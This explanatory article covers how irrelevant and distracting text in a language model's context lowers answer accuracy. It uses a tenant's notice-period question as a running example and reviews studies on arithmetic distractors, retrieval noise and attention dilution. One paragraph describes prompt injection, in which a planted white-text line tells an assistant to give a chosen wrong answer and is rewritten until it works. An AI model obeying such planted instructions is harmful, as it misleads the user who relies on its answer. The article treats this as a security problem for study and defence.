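# How reliably language models answer when the relevant information is mixed with distractors

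## The task of finding what matters in an input

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. It bases each prediction on its context, which is everything it receives before it answers, including instructions, earlier conversation, documents and the question itself. People now paste whole email threads, medical histories and contracts into these models, and much of that material is irrelevant to their question. The irrelevant text sometimes changes the answer, even though it should make no difference.

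A tenant who wants to move out pastes a long email thread with her landlord and two versions of her lease into a chat assistant, and asks how much notice she must give. The emails cover a leaking tap, a parking space and a neighbour's dog. The 2023 lease requires 30 days' notice, but she and the landlord signed a replacement in 2025 that requires 60. If local law leaves the matter to the lease and nothing in the emails alters it, one clause in the 2025 lease determines the answer, which is 60 days. If the assistant answers 30, she may owe a month's rent on a flat she has already left.

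That clause, together with the date at the top of its lease, is the evidence, meaning the part of the context from which the correct answer follows. The text about the tap and the dog is irrelevant, because deleting it would not change the correct answer. The 2023 lease is also irrelevant, though less obviously, because the answer would still be 60 days without it. But it has the same layout as the newer lease and a nearly identical sentence about notice, which makes it a distractor, meaning irrelevant text that resembles the evidence or the question closely enough to be mistaken for something useful. Some distractors do much more harm than others.

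### Three places to go wrong

The model has to find the 2025 clause, ignore the 2023 one, and work out the answer from the 2025 clause. It can fail at the first step by not using the 2025 clause and instead giving a figure that is common in leases, such as one month.

Models have trouble ignoring text that closely resembles the relevant passage. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber planted a sentence in long documents about the best writing tip someone had received from a college classmate. They then added near-copies, including one that credited a professor and another that ended by withdrawing the advice. A single near-copy lowered performance. The 18 models they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, are no longer the newest, but more recent evidence is available for outdated documents. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases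 in which official guidance or rules had reversed, and gave models one document containing the old position. Of the 83 medical questions GPT-5.5 had answered correctly, it got 74 wrong when given the outdated document.

The tenant's case is easier than that in one respect, since the newer text sits in the same context as the old one. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested a situation closer to hers. They asked models to check finished answers, some of which cited an internet technical standard that a later one had replaced. With the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents in the context, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each caught 23 of 24 such errors, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 17, and Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open model, caught 13. The researchers then added one line from an amendment record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force. With that line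 added, Gemini caught 1 error, GPT-5.5 and Claude caught 9 each, and Gemma caught none. The equivalent for the tenant would be an entry in a property manager's database that still lists the 2023 lease as current.

Even when a model has both clauses, it must work out which one applies. Ahmed and colleagues tested this step separately on 50 of their reversals, keeping the old document fixed and changing only the date of the question, which had little effect on the answers. When they added an explicit statement of when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Both models are older, so the size of the gap may differ in current ones. Still, the result suggests that a lease containing the words "this agreement replaces the lease of 2023" is a safer input than one with only a date on its first page.

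The answer may also require arithmetic. If the tenant gives 60 days' notice on 10 March, the notice period ends on 9 May, and a model can quote the right clause but miscount the days. Some designers therefore split the work into stages. *Logical Lease Litigation* (2025) describes a system for New York rental law in which a language model extracts the facts from a description of the case and a separate program, written in the logic language Prolog, applies the rules. This separation lets a person check whether a wrong answer began with a wrong fact or a wrong inference.

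### Tokens, windows and attention

Before a model processes the tenant's documents, software splits them into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and spaces. The number of tokens per word depends on the model. AI Toolbox, citing Anthropic's documentation, gives about 1.8 for recent Claude models, while Coursera repeats an older rule of thumb equivalent to about 1.3. If the emails and leases total 12,000 words, they would be roughly 16,000 to 22,000 tokens.

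A model's context window is the largest context it accepts, counted in tokens. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the model's huge body of training text. Anthropic lists a window of one million tokens for most of its current models, so fitting in the tenant's documents, which would take up about 2 percent of that, is no longer difficult. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, and that what goes into the window matters as much as its size.

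Attention is the calculation by which a model combines information from different parts of its context. For each token it processes, the model gives every token it can draw on an attention weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. A token with a large weight contributes more to what the model computes next. The model repeats this calculation many times, in parallel and in successive layers, with different weights each time. The word "attention" is a metaphor, and nothing in the calculation requires the large weights to go to the text a careful reader would pick. When the model is about to produce the number of days, it can draw on tokens from both notice clauses, and within any one of these calculations, weight given to the 2023 clause leaves less for the 2025 clause.

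A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. For the lease, those steps might list both clauses, compare their dates and count the days. This gives the model a chance to correct itself. But the steps also add tokens that the model draws on as it continues. If an early step wrongly gives the notice period as 30 days, the later steps can follow logically from it and still lead to a wrong answer.

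### Text that nobody has checked

The tenant chose what to paste, but in many products software makes that choice. It most commonly does so through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a search step fetches passages from a collection and puts them in the context before the model answers. If her landlord's company ran such an assistant, a search for "notice period" across its files would probably return both of her leases, a blank template and perhaps a lease for another building, because the search step ranks passages by how well they match the question. Dangerous distractors also match the question well, so RAG tends to retrieve them along with the evidence. Automatic retrieval can also bring in plainly irrelevant text. In many of the clinical-records projects that *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) describes, a large portion of the patient notes first retrieved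 were irrelevant, which slowed the model and sometimes led to spurious outputs.

Another source is the notes that some assistants save from earlier conversations and insert into later ones. If the tenant asked about her lease in 2024, a saved note might record her notice period as 30 days. The note was accurate when the assistant saved it, and she may have forgotten it exists.

An agent is a system in which a model chooses an action, such as running a search or opening a file, receives the result in its context, and then chooses the next action. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives representative figures for a session with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. About 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything, including 4,200 tokens of core instructions that the user never sees, the agent's notes from previous sessions, a list of tool names and the project's own guidance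 files. The user's request adds 45 tokens, and the four source files the agent then opens add another 6,900. Much of this material is there for good reason, and a programmer can ask for a breakdown of what has loaded and edit part of it. But the user wrote well under 1 percent of the context the agent starts with, and no one reviewed the rest with that request in mind.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models tools such as search and a calculator. The resulting agents scored higher than the models alone on clean questions, but lower than the models alone when the questions came with distractors. The researchers think this happens partly because a conclusion drawn from a distractor at one step becomes input to the next.

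### Why users cannot filter first

People often can't give a model only the information that matters, because knowing what matters is the expertise they came for. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, separate legal reasoning, which applies rules to a well-formed question, from "lawyering", the skill of finding the legally relevant facts in a messy story. Many people have no lawyer and must find those facts themselves. Lou and Shin cite figures showing that 98 percent of tenants in New York eviction cases in 2013 had no counsel.

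Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this gap on a small scale in *LexPilot*. They showed 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, the claims and facts of real civil cases for two minutes, then hid the material and asked each student to write to a legal assistant as the plaintiff. The law students included 86.6 percent of the details that experts had marked as key to the dispute, and the others included 68.1 percent. The two groups wrote messages of similar length, about 174 and 158 tokens, so brevity explains little of the difference. The evidence is thin, since it comes from only 16 students writing from memory. The exercise also measured what people leave out, whereas the tenant has put too much in, but she would need the same judgement to trim her documents. Pasting everything is the sensible choice for someone in her position, because she might otherwise keep the document titled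 "Lease" and delete the one titled "Renewal", and no model could then give her the right answer from what remained.

Users cannot remove text that they never see, such as retrieved passages, saved notes and tool results, and they seldom mark the important parts of what they do provide. Hong and colleagues point out that people rarely specify exact keywords for the relevant passages, so the model has to infer relevance from the question. The system therefore has to sort relevant text from irrelevant text, whatever its designers intended, and studies of what real users submit support this.

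### Clean questions and reliable answers

Most published scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A typical item would put the tenant's problem roughly as "A lease signed in 2025 requires 60 days' notice. The tenant gives notice on 10 March. When may she leave?" The item's writer has already found the clause and left out the old lease, so the score measures only the last of the model's three tasks. Lou and Shin call such results an upper bound on performance and argue that people without lawyers need to know the lower bound. They tested the idea by adding sentences describing scenery to 100 multiple-choice law questions, and the accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell. They present the test as a demonstration of method, and it is too slight to show much more.

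Needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide a sentence in a long document and ask the model for it, have been standard for years, so Lee and colleagues overstate the case when they write that existing benchmarks rely solely on clean inputs. Models achieve near-perfect scores on these tests, but the hidden sentence usually shares its wording with the question, and little else in the document resembles it. The tenant's documents contain two sentences that match her question equally well, and one of them is the wrong one. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model will answer correctly about her lease.

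Here, a model is reliable if it gives the right answer and keeps giving it when only irrelevant text changes. If the right answer is 60 days, an assistant that answers 30 every time is consistent but wrong. One that answers 60 days, but switches to 30 when the tenant also pastes the emails about parking, is also unreliable. Average accuracy can hide this second fault. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put thousands of meaningless made-up words in front of benchmark questions and found that GPT-5.5's overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any of four benchmarks. Across the models they tested, however, a small fraction of individual questions shifted markedly, some towards the right answer and some away from it.

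The requirement applies only to irrelevant text. If the tenant adds a signed amendment that shortens the notice period to 45 days, the answer should change. If neither lease had a date or signature, and nothing else showed which one was in force, the assistant should abstain, either by declining to name a number or by asking the tenant which lease she signed last.

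## Irrelevant, related and misleading text

Whether a piece of text is irrelevant depends on the question and on what else is in the context. Take a question q, evidence e that is enough to settle it, and some further text d. Write A for the correct answer. Then d is irrelevant to q, given e, if

A(q, from e and d together) = A(q, from e alone)

Both sides refer to the correct answer, the one a careful reader would reach, so the test doesn't depend on any model's behaviour. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the same criterion in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They added sentences to arithmetic problems and checked by hand that each one left the standard answer unchanged.

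A text's relevance doesn't determine its effect on a model, which has to be tested by experiment and is not always bad. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had to continue the words "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Its top choices included "love" and "football". Adding a sentence about Russia's main language in front changed its top choices to "Spanish" and related words. The added sentence was irrelevant because it contained no information about Argentina, but it showed that the answer should be the name of a language.

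### Hard cases

The tenant's superseded 2023 clause is irrelevant only because the 2025 lease covers notice. If the 2025 lease did not mention notice and had a line carrying over every term it left out, the same 2023 clause would be the evidence.

The same applies to a correct figure for the wrong year. If the tenant asks what rent she pays now, her 2023 rent is irrelevant, even though the figure is accurate and concerns the same flat. It becomes relevant if she asks how much her rent has gone up, or if the new lease sets the rent at 3 percent above the old one.

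She might also write "I think it's 30 days" at the end of her question. The correct answer is still 60, so her guess is irrelevant, but it is a tempting distractor because it already has the form of an answer. Although the guess is irrelevant, a good reply would mention it to correct it.

False text that looks official is harder to classify. For example, Shah and colleagues' amendment record wrongly listed an old technical standard as in force. If "correct" means true, the record is irrelevant, because the standard had been replaced. If "correct" means what a careful reader should conclude from the context, the record might be a good reason for doubt, and the best response might be to point out the conflict. The second reading is fairer to a model that can't check anything outside its context.

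In prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in a document, such as a line of white text telling the assistant to answer "30 days". The instruction is also irrelevant, in the sense that it doesn't change the correct answer. But unlike the old lease, it was written to produce a particular result, and the attacker can keep rewriting it until it works. Prompt injection is therefore a security problem, and a model that handles accidental distractors well may still be easy to attack.

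Anyone using the test should also apply it to all the added text at once. For example, an email offering 45 days' notice to tenants who return form B doesn't change the answer by itself, and neither does a signed copy of form B, but the two together do.

### From filler to near-duplicates

Irrelevant text varies in how closely it resembles the evidence. Filler is the least similar, such as a soup recipe pasted in by accident or the strings of made-up words that some experiments use. Related text is closer, like the emails about the neighbour's dog, which share names, an address and a landlord with the lease. A hard distractor is closer still, because it is on the same topic as the question but does not contain the answer. An example is an email about how much notice the landlord must give before entering the flat. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) gives the example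 of someone who asks the colour of Napoleon's horse and gets a passage about Joséphine's horse. Near-duplicates, like the 2023 notice clause, are the most similar.

Distractors mostly do more harm the more they resemble the relevant information, but the amount of text matters too. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (Chatziveroglou et al., 2025) tested 13 models on school arithmetic, and unrelated text seemed to do more harm than related text. According to The Decoder's *Irrelevant input causes LLM failures*, unrelated material such as encyclopedia entries and financial reports cut the number of correct answers by an average of 55.89 percent, while inessential text on the topic of the problem cut it by 7.01 percent. But the unrelated material filled up to 90 percent of the input window, and one model stopped responding when it received it, so the length of the text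 may explain the result more than its kind. One early reasoning model, o1-preview, was barely affected.

### One extra sentence in an arithmetic problem

Arithmetic problems suit this research because people can easily check that an added sentence is irrelevant. Shi and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school-level word problems, and used templates to create many versions of each, with one irrelevant sentence added per version. They varied whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned the same people, and whether its number was similar in size to the others. The resulting set, GSM-IC, contains 58,052 problems, and they tested a sample of 4,000.

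In one problem, Maria buys bars of soap that cost $8 and last two months each, and wants to know what a year's supply will cost. She needs six bars, so the answer is $48. The added sentence describes a neighbour who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a model from the GPT-3 family, had solved the original problem. With the neighbour present, it gave three different wrong answers under three ways of prompting:

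- When it wrote out its steps in ordinary sentences, it multiplied $8 by 12 and got $96, as if each bar lasted one month. It did not use the neighbour's number at all.
- When it first broke the problem into smaller questions, it decided that Maria buys a bar every 10 months. It then worked out a cost of $80 for 10 months, multiplied by 12 and got $960.
- When it wrote a short program, it multiplied 2 by 12 to get 24 bars, and the program returned $192.

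Only one of these errors uses a number from the distractor. In the $96 and $192 answers, the model mishandled a fact about the soap that it had handled correctly before.

Across the sample, accuracy with written-out steps was 72.4 percent, compared with 95 percent on the original 100 problems. The model solved only 6 percent of the original problems correctly whichever sentence was added. This is a strict measure, because each problem appeared in about 40 versions and one wrong answer disqualified it. The 95 percent is also inflated, because Shi and colleagues had picked problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Any change of wording might have lowered accuracy somewhat.

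Comparing kinds of added sentence avoids that difficulty, because every version contains an addition. Accuracy was 63.1 percent with on-topic sentences and 80.7 percent with off-topic ones. It was also lower when the sentence mentioned people connected to the characters (68.3 percent) than when the names were new (76.6 percent). The size of the number in the added sentence mattered less. Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy from 72.4 to 77.8 percent. Taking the most common answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1 percent, but the model still solved every version of only 30 percent of the original problems.

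In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) made the added remark look more like part of the calculation. They called the test GSM-NoOp, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. In the best-known problem, which *DIMSUM* (2025) reprints, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The small kiwis still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A model that treats the remark as an instruction to subtract gets 185.

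*DIMSUM* reports that o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, fails on this problem. Older and smaller Llama models solve it when the prompt includes an outline that marks the remark about size as background, so they can evidently do the addition. This is a single, well-known example, and a current model that answers 190 may have been trained on the puzzle.

### Counting the distractors

GSM-IC added only one irrelevant sentence to each problem, so it could not measure the effect of adding more. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built GSM-DC to measure this. A program first draws a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow runs from one quantity to another that it helps determine. The program finds the chain of points that leads to the answer, then adds a chosen number of extra points. Arrows can run from the chain to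 the extra points but never back, so the extra quantities cannot affect the answer. The program then turns the graph into sentences and shuffles them.

One problem asks how many meat markets a place called Arts Campus has. Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets. Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, or 4, and Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as Science Park has Zion Markets, or 16. The researchers record the answer as 1 because they keep only the remainder after division by 5, to avoid large numbers. One added sentence gives the number of supermarkets on a third campus, which nothing else uses. Another defines the number of seafood supermarkets as the sum of the three quantities above, so it uses the answer without affecting it. Because the added sentences in this design never affect the answer, they always meet the test for irrelevance, however many the researchers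 add.

The study tested six models with between 1 and 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination of distractor count and solution length. A solution was marked wrong if it contained even one incorrect equation or one quantity that the answer did not need. On five-step problems, the share of fully correct solutions fell from 43 percent with one distractor to 19 percent with fifteen for Grok-3-Beta, and from 26 percent to 2 percent for GPT-4.1. Final answers were correct more often than full solutions, including for GPT-4.1 with fifteen distractors.

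Yang and colleagues also report that errors grow roughly as a power of the number of distractors, with a larger exponent for longer solutions. For Grok-3-Beta, they give exponents of about 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five. An exponent of 0.49 would nearly quadruple the error rate between one distractor and fifteen, but their accuracy figures imply a rise from 57 to 81 percent, a factor of about 1.4. Longer solutions may well be more vulnerable to distractors, but the formula poorly predicts how much more.

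Distractors caused errors in both the choice of quantities and the arithmetic. The clearest figures are for LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model the researchers trained themselves. After training on problems without distractors, it used the right quantities in 41.3 percent of problems with distractors, and got both the quantities and the arithmetic right in 35.9 percent. Most failures began with the wrong quantities, but about one in eight solutions that used the right quantities still contained a calculation error. When the training problems included distractors, that fell to about one in fifty.

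The researchers then varied the number of distractors in the training problems. This table gives the percentage of fully correct solutions. The first two columns cover problems of up to 15 steps, the longest used in training, and the last covers problems of 16 to 22 steps.

| Training problems | Tested with distractors | Tested without distractors | Longer problems with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
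| No distractors | 35.91 | 81.95 | 13.19 |
| Few | 64.79 | 67.33 | 6.90 |
| Medium number | 65.79 | 69.39 | 7.23 |
| Many | 77.95 | 82.30 | 18.57 |
| Mixed | 73.23 | 78.09 | 15.33 |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems with distractors and did not lower it on clean ones. Training with only a few also helped on problems with distractors but made the model noticeably worse on clean ones, and the paper does not fully explain why. Even the best version solved only 18.57 percent of the longer problems. Adding a second model that scored each partial solution, so that the system could drop bad ones early, raised this to 24.17 percent.

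This is good evidence that training on difficult distractors can help. It is much less clear how far the benefit extends, because the same program wrote the training and test problems from the same templates, and the only model trained was very small. A model that has learned to ignore extra supermarkets in these problems may not ignore other kinds of distractors, such as an old lease.

### Four pieces of writing advice

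Distractors also differ from one another. Hong and colleagues planted a classmate's writing tip in long documents and used four hand-written near-copies as distractors, each wrong in a different way: the professor's tip, the withdrawn advice, the classmate's worst advice, and a tip from a high-school classmate. They tested the tip alone, with one near-copy, and with all four, placing the near-copies at random and repeating the test at eight input lengths.

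Four near-copies lowered performance more than one did, and some lowered it more than others. When the surrounding text was research papers, the high-school sentence had the largest effect. That sentence and the one about the worst advice also appeared most often in wrong answers.

Wording may partly explain this. The question asks about "writing advice" that the writer "got", while the planted tip uses "tip" and "received". The two most troublesome sentences use the question's words, so on the surface they match it better than the planted tip does. But the withdrawn advice also uses those words and appeared in fewer wrong answers, so wording cannot be the full explanation. Perhaps its closing words, "but not anymore", helped the models rule it out. Four sentences per topic are too few to separate these possibilities.

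The models also failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to abstain when uncertain, stating that they could find no answer. GPT models gave the most wrong answers, often with confidence. Both count as failures because the text contained the tip, but a confident wrong answer would be worse for the tenant. If the assistant told her the notice period was 30 days, she would have no reason to check her lease, as she would if it said it could not find the answer.

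Hong, Troynikov and Huber did this work at Chroma, which sells document-retrieval software and benefits if people conclude that models need carefully selected text. Chroma has published its code and test sentences, so others can check the results. The finding that near-copies harm performance is also consistent with the arithmetic experiments.

### When random documents seemed to help

Cuconasu and colleagues gave models real search questions along with the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, then added other passages. Some were hard distractors, which a search tool had ranked highly although they lacked the answer. Others were picked at random from Wikipedia.

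A single hard distractor lowered the accuracy of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, from 56 to 43 percent. Random passages could raise accuracy. Llama 2 reached 59 percent with 14 of them in front of the evidence, and another model, MPT, rose from 21 to 29 percent with four. The benefit depended on keeping the evidence next to the question. Llama 2 dropped to 35 percent when the evidence came first and 18 random passages followed it. A third model, Falcon, did not benefit from random passages in this experiment.

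The researchers also tested a more realistic setup, in which the search results might not include the answer. Adding 15 random passages to four search results raised Llama 2's accuracy from 19 to 25 percent. Adding sentences made of random words also helped. The researchers conjectured that a model's attention can become too concentrated on a few tokens, and that extra text spreads it out.

*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) offers a more mundane explanation. It reproduced the effect with the original setup and then examined the models' replies. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or the code NO-RES if no passage contained one, and the software cut off every reply after 15 tokens. The software also gave chat models the text without the formatting they expect around a user's message.

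Llama 3 scored 15 percent with the evidence alone and 69 percent with 12 random passages added. With the evidence alone, nearly three quarters of its outputs were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores with a note to extract an answer, and almost all of those counted as wrong. The random passages seem to have raised the score by stopping the model from producing placeholders, not by helping it read the evidence.

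Mazuryk and colleagues then used the proper chat format, allowed 100 tokens and removed the NO-RES instruction. Llama 3 scored 87 percent with the evidence alone and 85 percent with 14 random passages added. All five models they tested lost between 0.2 and 2.6 percentage points, though Qwen2.5 still gained about two points from random passages under a differently worded prompt. The 2024 result is not a good enough reason to add random documents to a working system.

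Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced the harm from hard distractors only with the original prompt, so the drop from 56 to 43 percent may also be partly due to the faulty setup. Other work supports the direction of the result, if not its size. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) used small models whose training data is entirely public and asked questions whose answers were in that data. Accuracy still fell as they added passages that did not answer the question.

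### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Sorting passages into random and distracting hides large differences within each group. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replaced the two categories with a score. They gave a model a question q and one irrelevant passage p, and told it to reply NO-RESPONSE if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect (DE) of the passage is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

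DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE, given q and p)

Suppose the question is when Abraham Lincoln was born and the passage gives only his son's date of birth. If the model would abstain with probability 0.3, the passage scores 0.7.

A high score could also mean that the model ignored the passage and answered from memory, so Amiraz and colleagues use the score only to compare passages for the same question, where memory should affect all the scores about equally. Scores agreed closely across open models of very different sizes. Passages with higher scores also harmed answers more when they appeared alongside the evidence, which is the case that matters in practice.

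The researchers also had a model write four kinds of distracting passage. The first kind, such as the Lincoln passage, discusses a related topic. The second describes an imagined or distant situation in which the answer would be different, such as what couples in ancient Rome did for a fifth anniversary. The third states a wrong answer in order to deny it, as in "it is a common misconception that", and the fourth states one only as a possibility. A careful reader would not accept a wrong answer from any of these passages, but would have to notice a few small words to avoid it.

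The score also confirms that search tools tend to rank the most distracting irrelevant passages highest. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the results by relevance, raised the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages near the top. Better search can still improve answers overall, because it also finds the evidence more often.

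## How distractors compete for attention

Attention weights add up to 1, so any weight a distractor receives is unavailable to the evidence. That may be why the 2023 clause is more likely than the emails about her tap to lead to a wrong answer for the tenant. Researchers have used the formula for attention weights, which shows how much weight a distractor can take, to explain why a modest proportion of hard distractors can cause most of the drop in accuracy.

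### From scores to shares

An attention head is one of the attention calculations that a model runs in parallel. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Suppose the tenant's assistant has written "You must give" and is about to produce the number of days. For each token in the context, a head takes a list of numbers for the current position and another for that token, multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by a constant. The result is the token's score, or logit, which can be any positive or negative number.

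The head then turns the scores into attention weights with a function called softmax:

weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + ... + e^(s_n))

Here s_j is the score of token j, n is the number of tokens the head can draw on, and e is about 2.718. The exponentials make every weight positive, and dividing by their total makes the weights add up to 1. The head uses the weights to average a third set of numbers, which carry the content it passes on. A token with a weight of 0.6 supplies 60 percent of that average.

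Only differences between scores matter, because adding 5 to every score would leave the weights unchanged. The useful quantity is therefore the margin, which is the evidence's score minus another token's score. If the evidence is a single token with score s_E, the margin of token j is m_j = s_E − s_j. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(s_E) gives

share of the evidence = 1 / (1 + sum of e^(−m_j) over all other tokens)

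A token that scores as high as the evidence has a margin of 0 and adds 1 to the sum. A token with a margin of 2 adds about 0.135, and one with a margin of 8 adds about 0.0003. The contribution keeps shrinking as the margin grows but never reaches exactly zero.

If an attention head could draw only on the "60" in the tenant's new lease and the "30" in her old one, and the "60" scored higher by 1, their weights would be 0.73 and 0.27. If the scores were equal, each would get half.

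### Dilution and competition

Enough filler can take most of the attention away from the evidence, even when each filler token gets very little. If every filler token has a margin of 8, the evidence gets about 3,000 times as much attention as each one. In a context of 1,000 tokens, the 999 filler tokens add 999 × 0.000335, or about 0.335, to the sum, so the evidence's share is 1 / 1.335, or about 0.75. The share falls to 0.23 with 10,000 tokens and to 0.03 with 100,000.

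The evidence would need a margin of about 10.3 at 10,000 tokens and 12.6 at 100,000 to keep its share at 0.75. Each tenfold increase in length adds 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, to the required margin. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) proves that, in general, the margin must grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

Hard distractors do the same damage with far fewer tokens. If the context stays at 1,000 tokens and hard distractors at a margin of 2 replace some of the filler, each hard distractor token gets as much attention as about 400 (e^6) filler tokens.

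| Hard distractor tokens in a context of 1,000 | Evidence's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 0.015 |
| 999 | 0.007 |

With 100 hard distractor tokens, the distractor weights sum to 100 × 0.135 plus 899 × 0.000335, or about 13.8, so the evidence gets 1 / 14.8 of the attention. Replacing a tenth of the context with hard distractors therefore causes 92 percent of the drop in the evidence's share that replacing all the non-evidence tokens would cause.

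Whether further distractors matter depends on how much attention the model must give the relevant information to answer correctly. The relevant information's share of attention still falls ninefold between 100 and 999 hard distractor tokens. If the model needed a share of 0.5, the first 10 tokens would make it fail. If it needed only 0.02, it would still answer correctly with 100 tokens and fail somewhere before 500. Predicting answers from these attention shares requires a further assumption.

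Some of the attention may also go to neither the evidence nor the distractors. Many models put a large weight on a token such as the first one in the context, whatever it contains. Such a token is called an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that a sink with half the total weight does more harm in a long context than in a short one. In the filler example, such a sink would reduce the evidence's share from 0.75 to about 0.37 at 1,000 tokens, and from 0.03 to between 0.01 and 0.02 at 100,000.

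### Replacing filler with hard distractors

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) tested whether accuracy follows a similar curve. They took questions from four public datasets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA, the last of which requires several steps of reasoning. They mixed the passage containing the answer with other passages of about 100 to 150 tokens each, in random order. At each total length, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, they raised the proportion of hard distractors from 0 to 100 percent.

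The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search had matched to the question. GPT-4o-mini checked that none contained the answer. The rest of the context was either a few repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky, or random Wikipedia passages. Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, each answered 200 questions in each setting. This table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, with the repeated sentences as filler.

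| Model | No hard distractors | 1 percent | 10 percent | 100 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5 | 35.0 | 29.0 | 23.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 69.0 | 45.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 77.5 |

To summarise each curve, Gao and colleagues divided the accuracy lost over the first 10 percent by the accuracy lost over the whole range. They call this the drop ratio. It would be 0.1 if every distractor did equal harm, but it is far higher for all three models. They report 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B in this setting. Their accuracy figures give 0.63 for that model and 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B, so they may have confused the two models. The ratio for Qwen3-Next-80B is 0.50.

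However, the "first drop" in the title can mean many passages. In a context of 128,000 tokens, 10 percent is roughly 100 passages, and even 1 percent is about ten. Ten hard distractors lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by only 1.5 points, a difference that could easily be chance with 200 questions, but they lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 20.5 points. In a context of 4,000 tokens, where 10 percent is about three passages, Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.0 percent with no hard distractors, 89.5 with 10 percent, and 82.5 when all the other passages were hard distractors.

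Random passages also distracted the models more than the repeated sentences did. With no hard distractors, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.0 percent among the repeated sentences but only 44.5 among random Wikipedia passages. Its score fell to 32.5 when 10 percent of those passages were hard distractors, and to 32.0 when all of them were. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 91.5 percent with either kind of filler on Natural Questions, but on HotpotQA its score fell from 90.0 to 69.0 when random passages replaced the repeated sentences. Tests that use a few repeated sentences as filler may therefore make a model look more robust than it would be with ordinary prose.

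### Retrieval heads and measured margins

The attention explanation holds only if models give hard distractors attention scores much closer to the evidence's than they give filler. Averaging over all heads would be a poor way to test this, because most heads have other functions. Gao and colleagues therefore looked at retrieval heads, the small set that brings relevant information from earlier in the context into the answer.

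Researchers usually find retrieval heads by hiding an answer among unrelated passages. As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) explains, they count how often each head locates a token in the hidden answer while the model copies that token, and keep the heads that do so most often. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found that models adapted from a base model, for example for longer contexts or chat, use the same retrieval heads as the base model. It also attributes the factual errors of some context-compression methods to the removal of these heads.

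*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that counting copied tokens misses heads that find relevant text when the answer paraphrases it. Gao and colleagues adapted that paper's alternative, which measures how much attention passes from the question to the evidence. They used attention scores instead of attention weights, because at 128,000 tokens many weights were too small for the software to represent. They used 50 questions to choose about 1 to 2 percent of the heads and measured margins on the other 150.

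This selection method is imperfect because a head that gives every token a high score can rank highly without concentrating on the evidence. Only differences between scores affect the weights. Still, the chosen heads separated the evidence from filler. In Llama-3.1-8B, filler had a margin of about 7 to 10 and hard distractors about 2 to 3, with an average gap of 5.83 between the two. Since e^5.83 is about 340, one hard distractor token competed roughly as strongly as 340 filler tokens. On that estimate, when hard distractors make up 10 percent of the distracting text, they account for about 97 percent of the competition.

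The gap shrank as hard distractors became more common, from 8.0 when they made up 1 percent of the distracting text to 4.1 at 90 percent. This is equivalent to a fall from about 3,000 filler tokens to 60. The first few hard distractors are therefore even more harmful than they would be if the gap were constant.

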